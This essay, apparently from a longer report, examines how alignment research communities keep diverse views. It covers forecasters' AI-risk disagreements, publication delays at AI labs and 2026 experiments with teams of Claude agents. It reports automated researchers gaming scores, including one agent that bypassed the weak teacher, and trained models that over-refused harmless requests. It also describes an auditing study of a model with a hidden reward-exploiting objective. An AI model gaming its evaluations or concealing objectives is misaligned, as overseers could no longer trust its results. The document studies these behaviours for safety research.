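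The institute therefore brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them, and the others were found through a wider search. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

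In the project described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of the risk. The project generated about 250 ideas for cruxes and collected forecasts on the best ones.

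| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean risk at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean risk at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 (median) | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future (median) | 2450 | 2045 |

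The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, but little of this came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move towards the other side.

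### Which disagreements explained the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise most of the other's arguments. Both groups listed the sceptics' argument that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. However, the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's corresponding argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

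These two framings can lead to very different risk estimates. If each of five independent steps has a 50% chance, the risk of extinction is about 3% when extinction requires all five and about 97% when survival does. People can agree on how likely each step is and still disagree about which outcome requires all of them.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement between the groups. The best crux for bringing them together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points.

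Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In one of the report's examples, a concerned participant gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate of the risk would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, which averages to their present estimate of 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to any discovery that would raise it to 1%, so even a good question can't be expected to move them far.

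Disagreements about the longer term mattered more. As the table shows, both groups expected powerful AI this century and serious trouble eventually, but the concerned group expected the trouble much sooner. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected a difference in method. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that many species died out after humans arrived.

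It may matter more for engineering independence that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. That is sensible for each person, but 11 people may then behave more like a few independent ones. If everyone waits for a trusted colleague to change their mind first, a good objection from the other camp could go unanswered for years.

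Most of the cruxes won't resolve until 2030, but one earlier forecast already has. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so both groups predicted it too late, and the superforecasters' error was twice as large. This favours the experts on the speed of progress. It does less to settle the disagreement about risk, because progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux for both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far accuracy about 2030 should count as evidence of accuracy about 2100.

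### When opponents can run an experiment

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) covers 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they had changed their minds, 24% said they had not, and the other 41% gave more complicated answers. Hardly anyone gave up their original theory. More often, they learned the conditions under which each side was right.

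These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. But there is good reason to expect views to shift more than in the forecasting study. These scholars designed an experiment together and then saw its results, whereas the forecasters had to argue about an event that may be decades away. Alignment researchers could run similar joint experiments where a rival agenda rests on a testable claim, such as that a certain kind of monitoring will catch deception in present models.

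Most network models omit criticism. The argument-based simulations include it, and in them a theory can survive an attack while its supporters look for a reply. This fits the hope that review can preserve disagreement, but the simulated researchers all agree on what counts as a successful attack. The forecasters did not, and one side was alarmed by a five-step argument that the other considered hardly any evidence.

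### Assigned and sincere critics

If rival camps don't listen to each other, a team could appoint its own critic, which seems to be better than having none. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that worked on a business problem by seeking consensus with groups that used a devil's advocate, someone assigned to attack the proposal. The groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together.

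Sincere dissent seems to work better still. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people assigned to argue for it as devil's advocates. The sincere dissenters led others to think of more and better solutions, even when the others knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned view. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. They may have felt they had now considered the other side.

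These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and no one's career was at stake, so the results may not transfer to research. They still suggest that a funder who wants an agenda criticized should pay someone who already thinks it is wrong. This only works if the field already has such people, so criticism depends on the diversity it is supposed to protect. Assigned critics, like the staff who write the UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketches, are easier to find and may be good enough at finding missing steps in an argument.

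### Separate teams and a hidden answer

Assigned critics are more likely to succeed when there is a definite fault to find. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated system that rates answers during training, including by exploiting that system's supposed flaws. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

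The teams in the exercise worked adversarially and in isolation. None could follow another's early guess, so the three correct answers were separate evidence that the investigators' methods worked. The fourth team seems to have failed because of its limited access, and a second team with the same limits might well have failed too. The chance of both failing could therefore be well above the 6% or so expected if each team had a 75% chance of success and their failures were independent.

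Later that year, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Supporters of working apart first would predict this increase. Nobody in this task needed to persuade a rival.

Many research agendas include a method that should detect or prevent some specific fault. A rival team could build a model with that fault and ask the agenda's supporters to find it. This would give the organiser a hidden answer to reveal afterwards, which a research agenda doesn't have on its own. Soares and the people he criticised couldn't agree on whether a sharp left turn will happen, so they couldn't have built a fair test of that, but they might have agreed on a smaller test.

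## Whether delayed disclosure helps the field or only those who delay

A test with a hidden answer works because one team temporarily withholds information from another. Some AI organisations also withhold their ordinary results, for much longer and usually for reasons unrelated to independence. Whether this helps anyone else depends on which results are withheld, from whom, and whether they are eventually released.

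### What each kind of delay does to the network

| Practice | What others stop seeing | What those who delay still see | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a programme private | All its results, including failures | Everyone else's published results | Until the organisation changes its mind, perhaps for ever |
| Publishing after a set delay | Its latest results | Everyone else's published results | A fixed time for each result |
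| Releasing separate teams' results together | Each team's results | Their own results and earlier published work | Until the release date |

A private programme cuts links in one direction, because its members still read everyone else's work. A fixed delay does the same if only one organisation adopts it. A joint release cuts the links between teams in both directions, then restores them all at once, as when the black hole teams compared their images.

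A set delay can help a whole community if everyone follows it. In the earlier example of six researchers, Ana, Ben and Eva gave up on the better method, B, after a bad first round because everyone saw all the results immediately. If they instead see their own results immediately and everyone else's one round later, Ben still gives up, but Ana's credence only falls from 0.60 to just above 0.50 and Eva's stays at 0.65, so both test B again. Then they learn how badly the first round went for the others. Each will carry on if at least six of her ten new trials have succeeded, and there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the two will carry on. The drawback is that good results also arrive a round late.

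### A group that reads but doesn't publish

The benefits are less evenly spread when only some people withhold results. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, simulated this with the 2010 version of Zollman's model, partly to represent industrial scientists who read academic papers but keep their own findings secret. Everyone in the simulation shares results within their own group, but only one of the two groups also shares with the other.

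In one set of simulations, two groups of six researchers chose between a method that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 49% of the time. The table shows how often each group settled on the better method.

| Arrangement | First group right | Second group right |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups share | 58% | 58% |
| Only the first group withholds | 63% | 56% |
| Both groups withhold | 56% | 56% |

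The withholders gain because the sharers have less evidence and so spend longer testing both methods. The group that used everyone's results in Wu's earlier simulations gained in the same way. The sharers get nothing in return, and they sometimes settle on the worse method while the withholders go on using the better one. The reverse can't last, because withholders using the worse method would keep seeing the sharers' good results and eventually switch.

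Each group therefore does better by withholding if the other shares. If the other group is already withholding, publishing doesn't change a group's own accuracy. Wu calls this a weak prisoner's dilemma and concludes that the community does best when everyone shares. That is true of the chance that everyone ends up right, which falls from 58% to 56% when one group withholds. But the average researcher is then right slightly more often, 59.5% of the time, and the chance that everyone is wrong falls from 42% to 37%.

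In the remaining 7% of runs, the withholders know the better method and the others never find out. If the withholders published all their data at the end, the others would have good reason to switch, and the whole community could be right 63% of the time. Wu's simulations don't include such a release, and a real one might come too late to matter. Still, this is a good argument for delaying disclosure rather than keeping the data secret permanently.

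A small group gains less from withholding. When a third of the twelve researchers withheld, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 67% when two-thirds did. Wu also tried a landscape search with 100 agents. The withholders always did at least as well as the sharers, but they beat a fully open community in only a little over half of the settings. Small groups were the most likely to fall short, because they didn't have enough people to search thoroughly around their best solution and sometimes dropped it for an outside solution that looked better at the time. A secretive institute with a few dozen staff may therefore harm its own chances as well as everyone else's.

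### Waiting until a result is certain

Researchers can also hold back a result until they are sure of it. *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* (Angere and Olsson, 2017) recommends this based on simulations in which 25 people try to find out whether a single claim is true. They investigate on their own, with an average accuracy of 55% in some simulations and 75% in others. They can also tell their neighbours whether they think the claim is true or false, but not why. They adjust how much they trust each source, including their own investigations.

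Unrestricted communication did harm. People's average confidence in the truth rose about five times as much in groups that never communicated as in fully connected ones. If most members happened to lean the wrong way at first, they kept repeating their opinion until others began to distrust their own correct findings. Requiring people to be more certain before they spoke didn't help by itself, but barring them from repeating a claim until their own investigations had produced new support for it did. With that restriction, adding links between people never lowered average accuracy, and the results were best when people spoke only if they were about 99% sure.

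This is an argument for publishing less, but not for telling fewer people. Once Angere and Olsson restricted what people could announce, the average person did best when everyone could hear everyone else. But the majority opinion was still most often right when people communicated rarely or not at all, so the best policy depends on whether a community acts on individual beliefs or on a vote.

Being 99% sure is a demanding standard when evidence is weak. In the earlier example of a test that a safe system passes 99% of the time and a deceptive one 95%, someone who starts undecided needs 34 passes in a row to become 80% sure that the system is safe, and 112 to become 99% sure. If researchers held back every encouraging result until then, they would publish very little about such tests. A warning may be worth publishing at much lower confidence, because an unnecessary precaution usually does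 less harm than a disaster.

### Sharing evidence or only conclusions

*Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025, Proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society) starts from the questions of how often scientists should communicate, with how many others, and what they should disclose. Its simulations mainly address the last. All ten agents communicate in every round, and the results are averages over networks in which each agent has two to eight neighbours.

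The agents spend 100 rounds collecting evidence about a true claim. Assaad compares four versions of the same group, in which the agents share their evidence, average their beliefs, exchange yes-or-no verdicts, or say nothing. When everyone interpreted the evidence correctly, sharing it worked best and averaging came second. Exchanging verdicts worked worst, and was the only method that led whole groups to agree on the wrong answer. The agents had new evidence every round, which is part of what Angere and Olsson recommend, but they announced a verdict even when their confidence was only slightly above 50%.

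In Assaad's simulations, sharing evidence was also sometimes worse than saying nothing. This happened on hard questions when some agents gave the evidence too much weight in one direction, and averaging beliefs worked best in those cases. Suppose 55 of 100 results support a true claim. An unbiased reader who starts undecided becomes 88% sure that it is true. A reader with the strongest negative bias in the simulations multiplies the odds by an extra 0.905 after every result, whether or not it supports the claim. That reader ends up almost 3,000 to 1 against the claim, and more data would make them more confident in the mistake.

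Given these results, it matters what a private programme eventually releases. If it publishes its data, others can check its interpretation, but a bare announcement that an approach does or doesn't work is the kind of message that did worst in Assaad's simulations.

### When researchers can choose whether to share

Most models fix what simulated researchers share. *Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing* (Wang, Civilini and colleagues, 2026) lets them choose whether to share. In the main example, five people estimate the proportions of two colours of ball in a box. Each draws one ball and can pay to tell every neighbour its colour. People who keep quiet save this cost but still hear from neighbours who share. Accurate estimates earn rewards, and people tend to copy neighbours who are doing well.

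Over time, either everyone shares or nobody does in nearly all rounds. If the two colours are equally common, a person's expected squared error, summed over both colours, is 0.5 divided by the number of balls they know about. When nobody shares, this is 0.5. When everyone shares, it is 0.1 in the complete network, where each person knows about five balls, and about 0.17 in the ring, where each knows about three. The complete network is therefore best if everyone shares.

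But a sharer in the complete network gives something up for each of four neighbours, compared with two in the ring. Sharers in a ring can also form clusters that benefit from each other and hold out against people who keep quiet. Of the 21 possible networks of five people, the complete network had the lowest rate of sharing, and the ring had the lowest average error. Full sharing reduces the error by 0.4 in the complete network and by 0.33 in the ring, so the ring does better if its members share more than 1.2 times as often. For example, the average error would be 0.34 if people in the complete network shared 40% of the time, and 0.30 if people in the ring shared 60% of the time.

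Nobody in this model chooses between research options, so the ring's advantage has nothing to do with exploration. It comes from getting people to share at all, and it depends on what sharing costs. For very large networks in which everyone has the same number of links, Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the best number. With two equally common colours and one ball each, it is

√(2R/c + 1) − 1,

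where R is the size of the reward for accuracy and c is the cost of telling one neighbour. The formula assumes that success has only a weak influence on whom people copy. When R is 6 and c is 1, the best number is about 2.6, so in practice two or three links. If the cost falls to a quarter of that, the best number is six.

A funder who paid researchers to write up their results, including the failures, might therefore make a dense network work better. But this would solve the problem only in Wang and colleagues' model, where people withhold to save effort. In Wu's model, withholding makes a group more accurate, so the group would have a reason to keep its results private even if publishing took no effort.

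### What the organisations were trying to achieve

In 2018, MIRI kept most of its research private, partly because explaining early ideas takes time. MIRI compared its unfinished ideas to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the physics into a few equations.

MIRI's concern about helping others build more capable AI depended on what kind of insight its research produced. Interval arithmetic, which tracks errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. MIRI thought an insight of this kind should spread as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, helped people invent modern machine learning. MIRI didn't expect to know in advance which kind it had found, so it favoured caution and "potentially very long delays".

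The policy also let staff discuss an idea with each other before deciding whether it was safe to release, so they became more closely connected to one another as the institute shared less with the rest of the field.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares reported that the private research that had excited him most, an attempt to find foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on today's machine learning, had "at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling this work back and looking for new approaches. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that, in their personal view, a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The dates suggest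 this push may have been a later effort.

This record doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. The project was ambitious and might have failed just as badly in public. Even when withholding helps in Wu's simulations, it improves a group's chances by only a few percentage points. But the record also contains no success that would support the policy.

Conjecture, the company that hosted Refine, published an internal policy in July 2022 that sorted information into secret, private and public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. Conjecture's stated aim was to avoid spreading ideas that could speed up the development of powerful AI. Unlike MIRI's policy, this one could stop colleagues from sharing ideas with each other, so it might have kept some of their ideas independent, though that wasn't its purpose.

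The motives of large laboratories are more commercial. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's design and training, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. A researcher at another company might spend those six months on a different approach, but the policy wasn't designed to encourage this. During each delay, DeepMind can also see other groups' published work while they can't see the papers it is holding back, as with Wu's withholding group.

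### What delay costs everyone else

Researchers outside the laboratory may repeat work that has already failed. Suppose a laboratory discovers that an approach doesn't work and publishes this six months later. If a new team starts on the approach at the beginning of each of those months, the six teams will together have spent 21 months on it by the time they find out. Some of this duplication is useful, because a second team may notice that the laboratory made a mistake. More duplication might have helped the peptic ulcer researchers. But nobody chose these six teams to check the result, and a funder could get a proper check by telling one of them about the failure and asking it to repeat the work.

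Safety findings can also be published late. A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses and said it publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to respond. Computer security researchers likewise commonly tell the maker of a product about a flaw immediately and the public after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that attackers don't hear about it before there is a fix.

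This kind of delay is easy to justify when one company can fix the problem. It works less well when, for example, someone finds that a popular monitoring method misses certain kinds of deception, because every laboratory that uses the method needs to know at once, including the discoverer's competitors. A sensible policy would therefore have separate rules for ideas that make AI more capable and for evidence that a safeguard doesn't work, even though a single paper may contain both.

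Delayed disclosure also keeps outsiders from checking the work. If a private programme would be equally silent whether it was succeeding or failing, donors can't tell from its silence which is happening. Even when it announces a conclusion, others may not know what to learn from it. Soares, for example, was unsure whether his project had failed because of how MIRI carried it out. Without the underlying work, a researcher elsewhere can't judge whether the same idea deserves another attempt.

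Secrecy can make the independence it creates hard to verify. If two private programmes reach the same conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether one influenced the other, since staff who change jobs or talk to mutual friends may have passed the idea on. Each programme could give dated records of its predictions, failures and outside contacts to a reviewer they both trust. The reviewer could later check whether the programmes had reached the conclusion separately, and the research could stay private in the meantime.

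## Whether different starting points matter more than fewer links

Teams of AI agents produce dated records of this kind automatically. Researchers can also give a team the same problem again after changing its instructions or communication links, which nobody can do with a real research field. Several research groups ran such experiments in 2026. Their results bear on two ways to keep a group from settling too early, which are giving its members different starting points and letting them see less of each other's work.

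### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each copy had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others.

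The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(trained student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that learns from the weak teacher and is right 75% of the time scores 0.75, because it closes 15 points of the 20-point gap.

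Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat answers and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 agent-hours and costing roughly $18,000. Their score is slightly inflated because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some trained a model repeatedly from different random starts and kept the best result. But the best method also worked on tasks the agents had not practised on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse.

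The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method's performance at that scale is unknown. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was too crude. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

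### The effect of assigned directions

The nine agents that reached 0.97 each began with a different research direction. These directions were "very ambiguous and short", according to the study (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). One was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which tries, without using labels, to bring out what a model already knows. Another was to use interpretability tools, and a third was to change how much weight each training example gets.

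A comparison team of nine agents received no distinct directions. According to Anthropic, these agents quickly settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times the human baseline, or a little below 0.69. The team given distinct directions also improved faster. Wen and colleagues report only one team in each condition, so part of the difference could be luck.

They measured the diversity of each team's ideas with Shannon entropy. Claude sorted the ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. If p is the share of agents working in a given family, the entropy in bits is

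H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all families in use. If nine agents work on nine different methods, each p is 1/9 and H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven work on one method and the other two on one method each, the terms are 0.28, 0.35 and 0.35, which add up to 0.99 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H makes these numbers easier to read: the nine agents have the diversity of nine equally popular methods in one case and of about two in the other.

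The directed team kept most of its diversity, while the other team's entropy fell quickly as its agents concentrated on self-training and a few other methods. The measure counts two very different kinds of self-training as one idea. It also doesn't depend on how good the ideas are, so nine agents on nine hopeless methods would still get 3.17 bits.

Both teams had the shared forum, so the comparison supports assigned exploration with open sharing but provides no direct evidence about sparse links. Fuller communication did better in some less formal tests. During development, agents did best when they could browse a complete local copy of everyone's findings, and worse when they had to search a database for them.

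Other development tests suggest that a director should assign areas rather than detailed plans. The agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. A fixed workflow also hurt performance, because it led agents to run full experiments before doing a quick check of whether an idea made sense. Wen and colleagues did not repeat any of these tests at full scale.

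### A larger test with human ideas

Four months later, a follow-up tested different starting points more fairly and found no benefit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. They also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose training methods for seven of the ten behaviours.

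The experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, had 21 teams. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent. The average results were too close to tell apart, though the teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead.

The five different ideas made the teams more diverse at first, with early entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. But this advantage disappeared within about 20 proposed methods, and later all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to little more than a single family of methods. Chen and colleagues calculated entropy over eleven successive proposals, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from April.

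The later study, with seven teams per condition, is better evidence than the April comparison, but the two tested different instructions. The later agents received a researcher's full proposal and had to implement it faithfully before they could abandon it, whereas the April agents received only a hint. The later teams also began with a shared survey of the literature and could see a leaderboard of everyone's methods, which may have drawn them together. If every team can see which methods are winning, teams with different starting points may need continuing measures to keep their work from converging.

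Chen and colleagues added such protection to one version of the experiment by letting agents test a proposal only if a language model had judged it surprising. The filtered search scored higher than the ordinary one on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and about the same on power seeking. In separate audits, where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

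Losing diversity may not always be a mistake. On two of the ten problems, agents switched together to a different training method because it worked better. Across all ten, the breadth of a team's ideas did not track its score. However, *Beneath the Diff* (2026) points out that automated researchers may narrow their repertoire to changes that reliably raise the score, even when these changes don't improve the underlying system. A team can therefore converge because it has found either a good method or a weakness in the test.

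Chen and colleagues also ran two teams of twelve agents for a week each on much larger models. Both stopped improving before the week ended. One found its best acceptable solution with 80 hours left, then made 112 more submissions without an acceptable improvement. The agents found higher-scoring solutions, but the researchers rejected them, mostly because the trained models had begun to refuse harmless requests. Neither run varied the agents' starting points or links, so it is unclear whether a more diverse team would have kept improving.

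### What happened without the forum

Chen and colleagues also removed the forum and leaderboard from one team working on sycophancy, so its five agents worked without seeing each other's results. The score was 23.3% with them and 17.1% without them. This score is the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that a method closes, averaged across benchmarks in a way that penalises neglecting any of them.

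This is weak evidence in favour of communication. Each condition was a single run, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than these two did. A six-point gap means little here, because a team with no internet access but a stored literature review scored 29.4%, six points above the team that had everything, and it is hard to see why losing the internet would help that much.

### Rings, stars and complete teams

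*The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) varied the links more systematically. It asked language models to find the formula behind a set of numbers. For each of 100 problems, five copies of a small Qwen model saw the same five rows of data and proposed formulas over ten rounds. In the independent team, each copy saw only its own earlier answers. In the ring, each also saw its predecessor's latest answer. In the star, four copies exchanged answers with a central one. In the complete team, each copy saw all five copies' answers from the previous round.

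The score, Q, is roughly −log₁₀ of the formula's error on new data, relative to the error from always guessing the average. A formula no better than that guess scores 0, and each additional point means the error is ten times smaller. For the main comparison, a fixed rule picked, of all the formulas a team had proposed, the one that best fitted the training data.

| Team | Difference in Q from the independent team | 95% interval |
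|---|---|---|
| Ring | −0.33 | −0.49 to −0.18 |
| Star | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.13 |
| Complete | +0.10 | −0.08 to +0.34 |

The ring's average loss to the independent team corresponds to about twice the error. The ring did worse on 75 problems and better on 21, though usually by very little. The complete team's result is unresolved because its interval runs from about 20% more error than the independent team to less than half as much. It won on 53 problems and lost on 42, and its typical gain was close to zero, so a few large differences account for most of the average.

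It is uncertain why the ring did worse. Its agents answered in turn, and each read what the previous agent had just written, so one formula could pass through all five agents in a single round. The complete team's agents always had to wait until the next round to read each other's answers. The ring typically produced only two distinct formulas per problem, compared with seven for the complete team and 8.5 for the independent one. Shi and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the number of distinct formulas and the score, so this repetition may not explain the ring's worse result. They conclude that they can't separate the effect of the ring's links from the effect of its timing.

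This ring is a poor test of Zollman's cycle because information could travel all the way around it almost immediately. All five agents also had the same data instead of running their own experiments, and they got no feedback on how well their formulas fit, so seeing a colleague's formula gave an agent another opinion but no new evidence.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers chose each team's final answer. The figures below compare the complete team with the independent one, using the same proposals each time.

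| How the final formula is chosen | Complete minus independent, in Q | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best training fit from any round | +0.10 | −0.08 to +0.34 |
| Best training fit from the last round | −0.75 | −1.56 to −0.25 |
| Most common formula in the last round | −0.78 | −1.59 to −0.28 |
| Most common formula across all rounds | −0.59 | −1.40 to −0.10 |

The complete team probably found some good formulas early and then dropped them. Only a rule that searches the whole record, not just the last round, can recover them. If research communities behave similarly, open communication does less harm where someone keeps old proposals and returns to them as evidence improves. But the selection rule in this experiment could check each formula against thousands of rows of data, which nobody can do for most alignment agendas.

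A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also did worse in the ring, by 1.18 points (interval −2.04 to −0.48) on a smaller set of 41 problems. The star and complete results were again inconclusive. Shi and colleagues treat the Qwen comparisons between networks as exploratory because they recorded their choice of comparisons only after seeing the results.

### Copies that separate by chance

Independent attempts helped more than any of the communication networks. With the same budget of 50 model calls, ten separate Qwen agents beat a single agent by 0.70 points (interval 0.41 to 1.03). But the ten agents found a formula better than guessing the average on only 38 of the 100 problems, so this is mostly evidence about a weak model on problems it couldn't solve.

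More capable agents also benefit from separate attempts. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of one agent on the same programming problem, with the same instructions and no contact between them. The copies' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the eight runs settled into five groups of similar solutions, which the paper calls idea basins. The runs stayed in their basins even with much more computing time.

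The remedy they tested resembles working apart and pooling later. At set times, four new copies receive all the files produced so far but not the conversation that led to them. They work separately, and the most successful one continues. On 13 long tasks, this method scored 0.78 on a common scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the best of four separate runs and 0.47 for one long run on the same budget.

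Both parts of the method seem to matter. On the 11 tasks where the researchers tested them separately, clearing the conversation alone raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55, splitting into four alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. In one packing problem, three of the four new copies stayed close to the old solution, while the fourth immediately moved to a very different one and finished well above the usual score. A researcher who inherits a colleague's data without the colleague's explanation of it might get a similar benefit, but could also repeat some of the colleague's mistakes.

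These results complicate the April study. Copies without assigned directions quickly became alike when they shared a forum, but copies with identical instructions drifted apart when they worked alone. Isolation might therefore produce some of the diversity that assigned directions produced in April. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks. The result from the sycophancy team that lost its forum is also a reason to doubt that the extra diversity would be worth the lost information.

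### How far copies can stand in for people

Nine researchers have different educations and experiences, so they probably need assigned directions less than nine copies of Claude, which have the same training and tend to think of the same things first. The April result may therefore overstate what a funder would gain by spreading people across topics. But researchers' starting points differ less in a field whose newcomers all read the same forum posts, and the disappointing result of Refine suggests that unusual people don't necessarily develop unusual agendas.

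People also hold on to ideas for longer than the jailbreak teams, which soon lost the diversity of their five starting ideas. A researcher who has built a career on an agenda rarely gives it up that easily. Different starting points could therefore have a more lasting effect on people, but people might also stay on a bad idea for too long, like Zollman's stubborn researchers.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* compares research on people with research on teams of language models and finds some of the same patterns in both. Adding members brings diminishing returns, and diversity helps up to a point, after which it makes the group unstable. The review warns against assuming that a result from one kind of task holds for another.

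The tasks are a bigger limitation than the agents. In all these experiments, a computer could score a proposed solution within hours or days. Anthropic chose its problem partly for this reason and says most alignment problems are much less tidy. Even with a clear score, agents found ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, one ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer. Researchers trying to decide whether a whole agenda is mistaken have no such score, so they can't tell as easily when to leave one idea for another, or which member of a team to copy.

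Nobody has yet tested assigned directions and communication links in the same experiment. Such an experiment could compare four kinds of team: those with different directions and a forum, those with only different directions, those with only a forum, and those with neither. With seven teams of each kind, as in the jailbreak experiment, this would take 28 teams. Using models from several developers would also show how much of the convergence comes from putting copies of one model together.
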